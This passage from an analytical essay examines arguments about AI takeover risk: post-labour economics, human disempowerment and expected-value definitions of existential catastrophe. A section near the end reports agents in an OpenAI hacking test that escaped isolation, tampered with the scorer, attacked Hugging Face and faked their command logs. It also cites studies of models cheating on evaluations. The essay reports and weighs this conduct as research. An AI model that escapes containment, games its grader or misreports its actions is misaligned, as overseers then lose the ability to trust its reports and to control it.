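A formal model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) has a similar structure. As AI takes over the last human tasks, labour income becomes proportional to the remaining human role multiplied by a measure of the surrounding economy's productivity. Labour income can therefore persist if productivity rises fast enough to offset the shrinking role.

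The condition is about total human income, so most people could become poorer while s × g rose if a few owners took nearly all the human share. It also assumes that people can buy more of what they need as output grows, which is not true of land. Suppose people and AIs rent land in the same market and spend the same fraction of their incomes on it. With 2% of all income, people would get 2% of the land, even though their total income has doubled. If they spent five times the fraction that AIs did, they would get only about 9%. Better farming could make up for some of the loss, but beyond some point there would not be enough land left to feed everyone.

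The same can happen with energy if supply grows more slowly than demand. If the price of a necessity rises by a factor p relative to other prices, people can afford as much of it as before only if s × g is at least p. For example, if someone's income doubles but electricity becomes five times as expensive, they can afford only 40% as much electricity as before.

It is unclear how soon this would matter. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimate that payments for natural resources make up around 5% of world income, and they see few signs that this share is rising. They expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world, but think that could take a long time. So one generation could do well from AI and leave its descendants competing for land.

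### What economic models predict

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) gives the most reassuring account of wages. He makes three main assumptions: computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, or "compute"; the supply of compute grows without limit; and markets are competitive, so workers and compute each earn what they add to output.

Restrepo then separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which people value but the economy can grow without. Energy production may be bottleneck work, and live performance may be supplementary. Computers eventually become able to do all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. From then on, a worker earns at most the value of the compute needed to replace them. Wages stay above zero because compute always has other uses, but they stop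 rising with output.

Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy's compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would come to 10²⁸, or one part in 10²⁶ of that total.

Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved into a zone without AI, they would produce exactly what they earned in the old economy. If that were more than they earn outside, the move would raise total output. But competitive markets already allocate work so that no such move can raise output, so wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones. The result applies to workers as a group, and Restrepo expects some to suffer sudden pay cuts when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do.

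The proof assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. A real zone without AI would also need farmland and power, and would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo admits this but expects the damage to be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of energy and land. Restrepo adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land as well as their labour. That is true of people as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land would receive none of the rent.

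*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites Barnett's much gloomier estimate that wages have about a one-third chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years and a two-thirds chance within a century. In that account, AI workers multiply faster than factories and infrastructure, so a huge workforce competes for limited equipment. Barnett and Restrepo disagree mainly about whether anything besides compute and people will be scarce enough to matter.

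Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also treat equipment as the bottleneck. Once AI can do every essential task, the share of income that goes to physical capital, including chips and robots, approaches 100%. The share that goes to human work approaches zero, and so does the share that goes to AI software, because developers can copy it onto any available machine. Someone who hopes to live off AI would therefore do better to own the hardware rather than the software.

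Trammell and Patel explain why this would make incomes much more unequal. Today a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more hammers, each hammer earns its owner less and workers' wages rise. Once robots can swing their own hammers, this no longer happens. Income then depends on who owns capital, which is already very unequally distributed. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and public share ownership over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If income became as unequal as share ownership, its score would far exceed the highest recorded for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

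In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages. In the first, human labour loses its importance, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems absorb a growing share of that output. In their model of the second stage, one AI entity owns all the capital and people own none. The entity spends part of its output on its own ends, the government taxes the rest, and people live on the tax revenue. The best tax rate depends on how much people prefer consumption now to consumption next year, and a common estimate of that preference gives a rate of about 4%.

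Even such a low tax could make people rich. In one numerical example, capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax. With a 4% tax it would grow by about 15% (0.96 × 1.2 = 1.152), and human consumption would grow at the same rate, doubling roughly every five years. But the model assumes that a government can collect the tax from an entity that owns everything, and according to premise 2, people will lack that kind of bargaining power.

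These results all concern an economy in which AI can do nearly all the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit's, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Growiec and colleagues expect that if progress stalled while some essential tasks still needed people, labour would keep a substantial share of income. Premise 2 would then lose most of its support.

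### If humans own the AIs

The strongest reply to premise 2 is that humans will own the AIs. Rob Wiblin put this to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, in an interview recorded in August 2025. Wiblin suggested that if people own all the AIs, the profits from the AIs' work flow back to people, who end up richer and in a sense more powerful than ever.

Duvenaud agreed that arrangements to keep the surplus in human hands were a good idea, but doubted that ownership alone would protect people for long. He gave the example of the English aristocracy, who before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. They mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as he understands it, even became slightly poorer. He also pointed to kings, who once owned everything and became figureheads with a small income and little room to act.

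Human owners might end up in a similar position, with a legal claim to an economy thousands of times larger than today's that they neither ran nor understood. Duvenaud thinks it is unclear whether anyone would keep respecting that claim. He expects a comfortable period first, perhaps a long one, and then trouble when land or energy becomes scarce. A family living on its own acre might then seem "criminally decadent", because a government or economy could use the same land and energy to run millions of virtual minds.

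The aristocrats are an imperfect comparison, because they owned the old source of wealth while other people built the new one. Today's homeowners may be in that position, but shareholders in AI and chip companies are not. The kings fit better, since they kept their claims after losing power. But constitutional monarchs are still rich, which suggests a small share of a growing economy can be worth having for centuries. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep some small rent forever. His answer is a good reason to think human owners are vulnerable, but it doesn't show they would probably lose what they own.

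Growiec and colleagues describe a case between these two outcomes, in which AIs control their own earnings but still respect human property. A "relatively stagnant" human economy continues beside a booming AI one. The human share of the total shrinks towards zero because the AI economy grows, even though people can keep roughly what they had. They add that two economies on one planet may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that capable AIs might then ignore human property rights.

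The ownership reply also doesn't help people who own nothing. They depend on owners choosing to share, or on governments being able to make them. Growiec and colleagues favour either giving everyone capital they can't sell or paying a basic income from taxes on capital. They warn that owners would have an incentive to lobby against letting the basic income rise with profits. They also find that, for the people left out, it makes no difference whether the gains go to foreigners or to autonomous AIs. A person can therefore lose their livelihood in the way premise 2 describes without any AI taking power.

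Bargaining power affects whether people could insist on a share. Restrepo says that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that after AGI the economy would not need their work. A strike would then be no threat. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which may remain widespread when the ability to produce does not. They hope that societies can find safe ways to keep power widely shared, much as people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit. They also argue that redistribution would be easier because governments would no longer need to reward hard work, but harder because owners could quickly move new investment abroad.

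*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes human-owned companies for AI agents and relies on politics for much of the protection. It predicts that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud thinks competition between countries would leave voters little choice, because any party in office would face the same pressure to restrict the freedoms of people who were no longer economically useful. Neither prediction has been tested, since no modern state has had a population with almost no economic use.

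### Influence over one's own life in chatbot use

There is some direct evidence about personal influence, the part of Garfinkel's version that income figures leave out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot, when they wrote the paper. The other two authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

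The authors call people disempowered in a situation if they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's true values, so the study mostly measured the potential for each of these:

- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
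- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to the AI.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI has written word for word.

One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe problems, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Some conversations also showed signs that harm had actually occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or regretting a message. Actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%.

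The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential got higher approval than average. They also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025. The authors don't know why, and the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed.

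These are rates per conversation, so they don't show how many people were harmed. The study used single transcripts and could not follow anyone afterwards. Its counts of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking an AI's advice may never return to say so. It also can't show whether the chatbot caused a user's false belief or the user already held it.

The study is even more limited as evidence about society. It counts people as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values within it, so a prisoner can be empowered and a millionaire disempowered. It therefore doesn't measure income, property or bargaining power. Sharma and colleagues describe the disempowerment in Kulveit's paper as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the kind they study. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AIs outcompete people working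 alone. If the people in those teams had stopped acting on their own values, more and more important work would stop reflecting human values. The study has no data on whether this is happening.

### Whether owning things is control under another name

Losing income, property and personal influence is arguably still a loss of control. Owning a field largely means having the right to decide who may enter it and what grows there. Money lets its owner direct other people's work, and bargaining power is a form of what Bales calls power over people. A writer who replaces "humans lose control" with "humans lose influence over resources" may therefore seem to have changed only the wording, and the new premise would fail the test that the harm must be described without a word for control.

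The objector denies only that humanity has chosen its long-run direction, and people can lose resources whether or not it has. A woman who owns a cow decides when to milk it, and she would lose something real if a stronger neighbour took it. The objector's own example, the spread of farming, included such losses. Some hunter-gatherers lost land that had fed their families, although no one had ever chosen the direction of the species.

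This table separates the two:

| Case | Can most people secure what they need? | Does humanity steer its future? |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers before farmers arrived | Usually, outside bad years | No |
| Rich countries today | Mostly | No, if the objector is right |
| Human and AI economies side by side | Yes, while AIs respect property and land stays affordable | No |
| Korinek and Lockwood's second stage | Only while a government can tax the AI | At most through the tax |
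| *The Matrix* | No, though the machines feed them | No |

Whether people's needs are met can vary even when humanity's ability to steer its future hardly changes. A humanity that did steer its future might also choose to abolish private property. Owning things is a form of control, but only personal control, which the objection doesn't deny. The premise is still safer if it avoids the word "influence" and names what people could no longer obtain, such as food, housing and energy.

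Relative disempowerment is harder to defend as a loss. Kulveit and his co-authors describe the loss as humanity's ability to direct economic resources towards its chosen ends. If that means each person's ability to spend money on their own ends, people whose incomes have doubled usually have more of it than before, even with 2% of the economy. If it means humanity's ability to choose together what the whole economy is for, the objection still applies, because the objector says people never had that ability.

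A writer can avoid this choice by treating the small share as a danger rather than as the harm itself. Some goods, including political influence to some extent, go to whoever spends most. People with 2% of all income could lose a lobbying contest over property law to opponents with the other 98%, and then lose their land. The harm would be the loss of the land, and the writer would have to show that such a contest is likely and that people would lose it.

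## Restating it as a loss of the future's value

People with a tiny share of a huge AI economy might live better than anyone does today. Some authors would still count the takeover that left them with that share as an existential catastrophe, because of what the AIs do with the rest. Ord (2020) writes in *The Precipice* that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and that a civilisation able to travel beyond it could have trillions of years and billions of worlds. If AIs fill those worlds with something worthless, most of the good the future could have held is lost.

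A value version of the argument treats the shortfall in the future's value as the harm. It covers futures that a survival version leaves out, such as AI takeovers without mass death, which Christiano includes in his 46% estimate for a ruined future. Authors have defined the loss as either lost potential or lost expected value, and the choice affects whether the argument still involves steering the future.

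### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), defining an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A badly programmed superintelligence appears twice in his list of such outcomes. In one entry, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In the other, it takes over and pursues its mistaken goals, leaving an advanced civilisation that achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. Bostrom calls outcomes like this takeover "shrieks", and they need not involve anyone dying or even living badly.

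He also describes "whimpers", in which a civilisation slowly evolves until the things people value have disappeared or almost disappeared. Assadi's evolutionary future could end this way without AIs seizing anything.

Carlsmith borrows Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord explains this as getting locked into a bad set of futures, which could happen without any immediate suffering. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his comparison with parents who decide not to educate their child. The child isn't suffering yet, but the decision may already have ruined its adult life. Similarly, permanently freezing civilisation as it is now would be a catastrophe if humanity could have achieved far more.

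Lost potential is an awkward measure of a disaster that leaves some hope of recovery. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that controls the world and leaves people a slight chance of escaping. If the regime counts as permanently destroying humanity's potential, an escape would show that the loss wasn't permanent. Yet people have much the same reasons to prevent this regime as one they could never escape.

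Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The expected value of the future is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their likelihood, where "value" means whatever we care about. By this definition, a catastrophe occurs as soon as the regime takes over, and another occurs if the chance of escape later disappears.

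### The expected-value version

With this definition, the argument becomes:

1. Misaligned AIs will take over.
2. The future will have a far lower expected value after a takeover than it would have had without one.
3. This loss will be permanent.
4. So the takeover will be an existential catastrophe.

These premises can be true even if nobody has steered the future or ever will be able to. Similarly, a flood can make a valley better or worse for farming even though nobody directs the river.

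Suppose only two futures are possible. In the good one, worth 100, vast numbers of people live well for a very long time. The poor one is worth 10, on a scale where immediate extinction would be worth 0.

| | Chance of the good future | Chance of the poor future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a takeover | 50% | 50% | 55 |
| After a takeover | 5% | 95% | 14.5 |

The takeover removes 40.5 of the 55 points, or about 74%. The calculation is the same whether the 50% chance of a good future depends on wise leaders or on luck and competition.

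Whether 74% is enough for a catastrophe depends on where the threshold is. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a condition that, in simpler notation, is:

V(before) − V(after) > α × (V(before) − V(extinction))

V is the expected value of the future, and α is the fractional loss that counts as large. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The takeover in the table counts as a catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. The formula measures losses against painless extinction, so it doesn't require a zero point on the scale of value. A future worse than extinction counts as a loss of more than 100%.

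Because the definition compares the future's expected value with its value "before" the event, an outcome that was already nearly certain lowers it very little, as Greaves points out. Someone who thought a takeover 95% likely would value the future at about 16.5 beforehand (0.95 × 14.5 + 0.05 × 55), so the takeover would reduce that value by only 12%. Applied strictly, the definition implies that the people who are surest of a takeover can't call it an existential catastrophe. Comparing a takeover with no takeover, as the table does, avoids this odd result.

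People might also fail to notice the loss. Greaves describes a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. If they learned the truth, they would expect a much worse future, but the catastrophe would have happened years earlier. She therefore prefers to measure how much value an event would destroy, rather than how much people would lower their estimates of the future's value on hearing about it. This reasoning would also apply if AIs took over quietly.

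### What "potential" could mean

Greaves considers three meanings of "potential". To compare them, suppose that without a takeover, humanity would have a 90% chance of the good future if it acted as well as it could, and that after a takeover, nothing humans did would make any difference.

| Meaning of "potential" | Without a takeover | After a takeover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the best future still possible | 100 | 100 | None |
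| Expected value | 55 | 14.5 | 74% |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | 91 | 14.5 | 84% |

Greaves rejects the idea that potential is the value of the best future still possible, because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not reduce potential in this sense.

She also thinks it unhelpful to assume that humanity acts as well as it can. Many of the catastrophes that worry people would happen because somebody acted badly, and this assumption rules them out. For example, a dictator who acted as well as possible would resign. That leaves expected value, so she concludes that the two definitions are equivalent and that dropping the word "potential" would be less confusing.

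Her argument about the dictator is weaker when the rulers are AIs. Misaligned AIs would not give up power just because humans behaved perfectly, so a takeover would still destroy most of humanity's potential, if "potential" means what humanity could achieve by acting well. This definition is also the closest to the potential to steer the future, so a writer who thinks losing the chance to choose is part of the harm has some reason to keep this definition, provided "humanity" doesn't include the AIs.

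### The potential version and the last opportunity

A potential version of the argument keeps steering as a possibility:

1. Humanity could come to choose its long-run direction.
2. A takeover by misaligned AIs would end that possibility for good.
3. The future that humanity chose would be much better than the one it would otherwise get.
4. So the takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

This is close to Garfinkel's idea that humanity may miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future. The premises are compatible with the objector's view of history, because humanity can lose a potential it has never used.

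Another reader of Garfinkel's note suggested a stronger claim, that humanity has never really controlled its future, but that AI is now bound to take control of it somehow. Shaping the transition to an AI-controlled future would therefore be humanity's first and last opportunity to take control. The reader accepted that this is less likely than the claim that AI is one opportunity among several, but thought it would matter so much more that people might be justified in "wagering" most work on AI risk on it.

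The wager has some logic to it, since missing this opportunity matters less if there will be others, so work on AI matters most if there won't be. That is a reason to act as if the claim were true, but it doesn't make the claim more likely.

The weakest part of the claim is that AI will end up in control. Assadi describes a future in which digital minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions, while copying and modifying themselves in uncontrolled competition. Minds that worked harder or feared failure more might displace the rest, and their goals could change in ways almost no one would have chosen beforehand. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. Humans would have lost their influence, but the AIs would have no more control over the future than the first farmers had.

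### Three ways to get the chance to choose

Humanity can take this opportunity only if it meets one of the conditions Assadi lists: a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage.

A world government could ban practices that help a country compete but people don't want in the long run. Countries might cede power to it gradually, or one country might conquer the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% in the Industrial Revolution, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to something like 95%. But a world government would have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

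Coordination without a government can work on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries find this harder, because they often can't reveal how strong they are without helping their enemies, and they have no reliable way to bind themselves to a promise.

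Rivals might one day build robots together to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with them. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest about a nuclear disarmament treaty. The winner wrote innocent-looking inspection software that would accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes.

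Space might eventually provide a strong defensive advantage, as the sea once did for the Andaman Islanders, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Anyone who wanted this protection would have to survive the competition until then, and might have to give up a great deal of consumption along the way.

AI could help bring about any of these conditions, which supports the idea that it offers an opportunity. But none of them is sufficient, because choosing the future would also require knowing a great deal about the long-run effects of different policies. Assadi leaves open whether anyone could know this much.

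A takeover could also satisfy one of the conditions for the AIs instead of for humanity. AIs that ruled the whole world could end competition, and they could keep their goals fixed by correcting copying errors and resetting any system that drifted. But by Assadi's standard humanity would not have chosen its future, because no humans would have decided what those goals were. The first-and-last claim is most convincing in this case, since such AIs might never give humans another chance. If many AIs compete instead, there could still be a later chance to stop the competition, though by then the competition might already have changed what everyone wants.

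### When a missed choice is a loss

The value lost through a missed opportunity depends on Garfinkel's caveat that people would have to choose something better than the default. Suppose that, without a takeover, humanity has a 25% chance of getting to choose, and that the good future is 80% likely if it does and 40% likely if it doesn't. The good future is then 50% likely overall, as before (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40).

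- Expected value if humanity chooses: 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 10 = 82
- Expected value if nobody chooses: 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 10 = 46

The chance to choose therefore adds 9 points to the expected value of the future (0.25 × 36). On these numbers, the takeover lowers that value by 40.5 points, and losing the chance to choose accounts for 9 of them. The other 31.5, more than three quarters of the loss, are lost because the AIs produce a worse future than humans would have produced without steering.

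If humanity would choose badly, with only a 30% probability of bringing about the good future, the chance to choose would be worth *minus* 2.25 points, so losing it would be a small gain. Humanity could plausibly choose badly, because the most obvious way for it to choose is through a world government. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state would have no outside world where its rulers could see a better way of life, and could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

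Even with the more hopeful numbers, a missed opportunity would remove only 9 of the 55 points, or 16%, if nothing else went wrong. That is far below Greaves's lower threshold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for what humanity would have missed is an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that makes the future's expected value much greater. The origin of life may have been one. They note that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so under it, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. Someone who uses expected value has to show that humanity was fairly likely to take the opportunity and that taking it would have made an enormous difference.

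### The cost of relying on value

Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad if AIs killed nearly everyone, but people agree much less about what makes an entire future good. Bostrom concedes that we can't tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. Suppose a desirable future must include as many of the people alive today as possible. If an advanced civilisation took eighty years to arrive, and nobody found a way to extend life, most of those people would die first. Bostrom notes that on this view even a smooth transition of this kind would be a major existential risk.

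The scores of 100 and 10 also depend on the assumption that it matters how many people ever live. They fit the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever exists. On this view, an empty galaxy that could have held trillions of happy people is an immense loss. Greaves notes that it is less clear what follows from a person-affecting view, on which, roughly, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who hold such a view might find nothing wrong with a takeover that left everyone alive and rich. Those who care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness might even prefer a smaller future.

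A future run by AIs could also have high value. Greaves writes that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if AIs replaced humans as the dominant species, as long as the AIs were also intelligent and sentient. Even AIs that felt nothing might create many other beings with good lives. If these possibilities made the good future 60% likely after a takeover, the future's expected value would be 64, and the takeover would be an improvement.

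Ord's definition doesn't rule this out, because by "humanity" he means something like all intelligent life that originates on Earth. He also warns of the opposite mistake, in which people deliberately replace themselves with machines that can't feel anything, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. The value of an AI civilisation may therefore depend on whether the AIs are conscious, and people might not be able to tell.

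Premise 2 of the expected-value version needs a separate argument that misaligned AIs usually wouldn't produce something worthwhile. Showing that they are misaligned is not enough, because goals that nobody intended could still have worthwhile results. A writer could count only what is good by human values, but would then have to say which humans' values count, since Hanson expects later generations' values to change a great deal anyway.

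*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that even if humanity avoids extinction and AI takeover, the future could still fall far short of what is possible. If the good future were only 10% likely without a takeover, the expected value would be 19 instead of 55, and a takeover would reduce it by 4.5 points, or 24%. The expected loss from a takeover is therefore smaller for people who expect humanity to do badly on its own.

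An example with only two futures, one excellent and one poor, may also make large losses look more common than they are. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against assuming that nearly all likely futures are one or the other. If many fall in between, a takeover might destroy a third of the future's expected value. That would be an enormous loss, but it would not count as an existential catastrophe under either of Greaves's thresholds. Convergence Analysis would call it a "non-existential trajectory change", a category it says can still be important.

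## Checking the premises about AI power, misalignment, permanence and action

If a writer redefines the harm so that it no longer involves loss of human control, the argument's other premises may still refer to control. Nearly every version includes the premises that AIs will be powerful and misaligned and that the damage will last. Most writers add that people should act to prevent the damage. A writer can test each premise by removing any reference to human control and checking whether it is still plausible.

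### How much power AIs would need

Premises about AI power often describe AIs as taking power from humans, which suggests that humans had it first. The premise can instead be:

*AIs will be able to cause the harm, and nothing will stop them.*

This doesn't require humans to have ever had the same power. The dinosaurs never had the power to set fire to forests across a continent, but an asteroid with that power still killed them. Bales makes a similar point by citing the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who remarked that anyone who plants trees or poisons a forest decides what later generations will have to live with.

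The words "nothing will stop them" do refer to what humans can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses the relationship as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for AI systems' relevant capabilities at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt what those systems do. The paper warns that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a growing gap between them does not by itself prove danger. The rewritten premise needs C_control to be too low when the harm occurs, and makes no claim about what humans controlled before then.

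How much power the AIs need depends on the harm. Bales finds that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely powerful AIs. An AI whose only goal is to give good advice about one share trade in the next minute has little use for the world's farmland. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or scale, might have a use for nearly everything. But people would lose everything only if such an AI could also seize nearly everything. If humans still had weapons destructive enough to make an attack on Earth too damaging to the AI, even a selfish AI might leave them the planet and take the rest of the galaxy.

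The survival version therefore has the hardest power premise to defend, at least if the deaths come from a takeover, because AIs must be able to reach people everywhere and overcome their efforts to survive. The resource version can work with much weaker AIs. Bales notes that many systems, each taking only a little, might together leave people without what they need, as locusts can strip a field although no single locust eats much. Companies could also replace workers with AIs that couldn't seize anything. But these cases don't show that humans would go extinct, so a writer who starts from them can't assume extinction.

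Bales lists reasons to expect AIs to gain power, including their skill, their numbers and people's willingness to hand power to them. These are all predictions about the future, and the objector's account of the history of farming doesn't count against any of them.

### Misalignment as something nobody stops

"Developers cannot control the AI" can be rewritten as "the AI does harmful things and nobody stops it", which makes two claims. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an AI is aligned to its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend, but they might still control a misaligned AI if their safeguards are good enough. Evidence of misalignment therefore supports only the first claim. The second needs a reason to think the safeguards would fail, such as evidence that the AI resists correction. Such an AI would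 be harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably.

"Stops" still implies control, but over a machine, and people plainly control most machines. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found the term "loss of control" in several other industries. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in the car industry that a car leaves the path its driver intended. The no-prior-control objection is about the direction of civilisation, so it does not apply to control over a machine either.

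An objector might answer that advanced AI is an exception because developers have never fully controlled it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives some evidence for this, reporting that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents, meaning AIs that carry out tasks by themselves, will stay inside their test environments. But the rewritten premise doesn't require that anyone was once able to stop the AI, and an AI that developers never fully controlled could still do harm.

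The rewritten argument leaves out the view that loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside losses of money or life. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) describes some authors as holding this view. On this view, an AI's escape from its developers could be a harm even if the AI then did nothing. The rewritten argument treats the escape only as a danger, so the writer has to say what the AI might do next.

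### How far current AIs depart from instructions

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

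Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so they organised projects to fool or tamper with the scoring. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR found that some took part despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task. Agents also learned to fake which command they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small-scale fakes of this kind.

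The investigation had limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, and examined only the period and questions that OpenAI had agreed to. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents under investigation rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and that their tampering was mostly aimed at an automatic scorer.

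The attack is good evidence for the first half of the rewritten premise, since the agents did something harmful that nobody had asked them to do. It supports the second half only over a period of days. It also shows how AIs could do harm while pursuing a goal as modest as a passing grade.

Clearer instructions reduce this kind of behaviour but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under ordinary instructions to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

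How a company trains a model seems to matter a lot. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, but its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes no clear trend as models become more capable. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, the rates for recent models range from 0.8% to 62.8% of attempts at ordinary tasks. A writer therefore can't assume that more capable AIs will disobey more often, though they could do more damage each time they did.

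There is also a large gap between cheating on a test and seizing power permanently. In a progress report published in June, before the attack, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* is similarly cautious. It reviews 19 studies of behaviour such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judges loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Its main criticism is that the experiments were too artificial to predict what AIs would do in ordinary use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it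 does not include the later attack on Hugging Face. The criticism applies less to that attack, which began in a test but in which the agents broke into a real company.

### The same harms from AIs that obey

The misalignment premise may be unnecessary. Garfinkel argues in the forum note *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* that all three replacements for "losing control of our future" could come true even if AIs did roughly what their users intended.

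The same is true of the four restatements of the argument. This table gives an example of each harm with and without misalignment.

| Harm | If AIs pursue goals nobody intended | If AIs do what their users want |
|---|---|---|
| Death | AIs kill people who might resist them | Governments use AI weapons in a war that destroys nearly everyone |
| Lower welfare | AIs run the economy for their own ends and let living conditions collapse | A ruler with an automated army stops providing for the population |
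| Lost resources | AIs seize land and energy | Owners replace their workers and keep the income |
| A less valuable future | AIs fill other planets with something worthless | A dictator uses AI to make a bad regime permanent |

In the right-hand column, control over AI systems is part of the problem. The dictator's AIs are dangerous because they are obedient. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly notes that human misuse can begin with a system working as intended.

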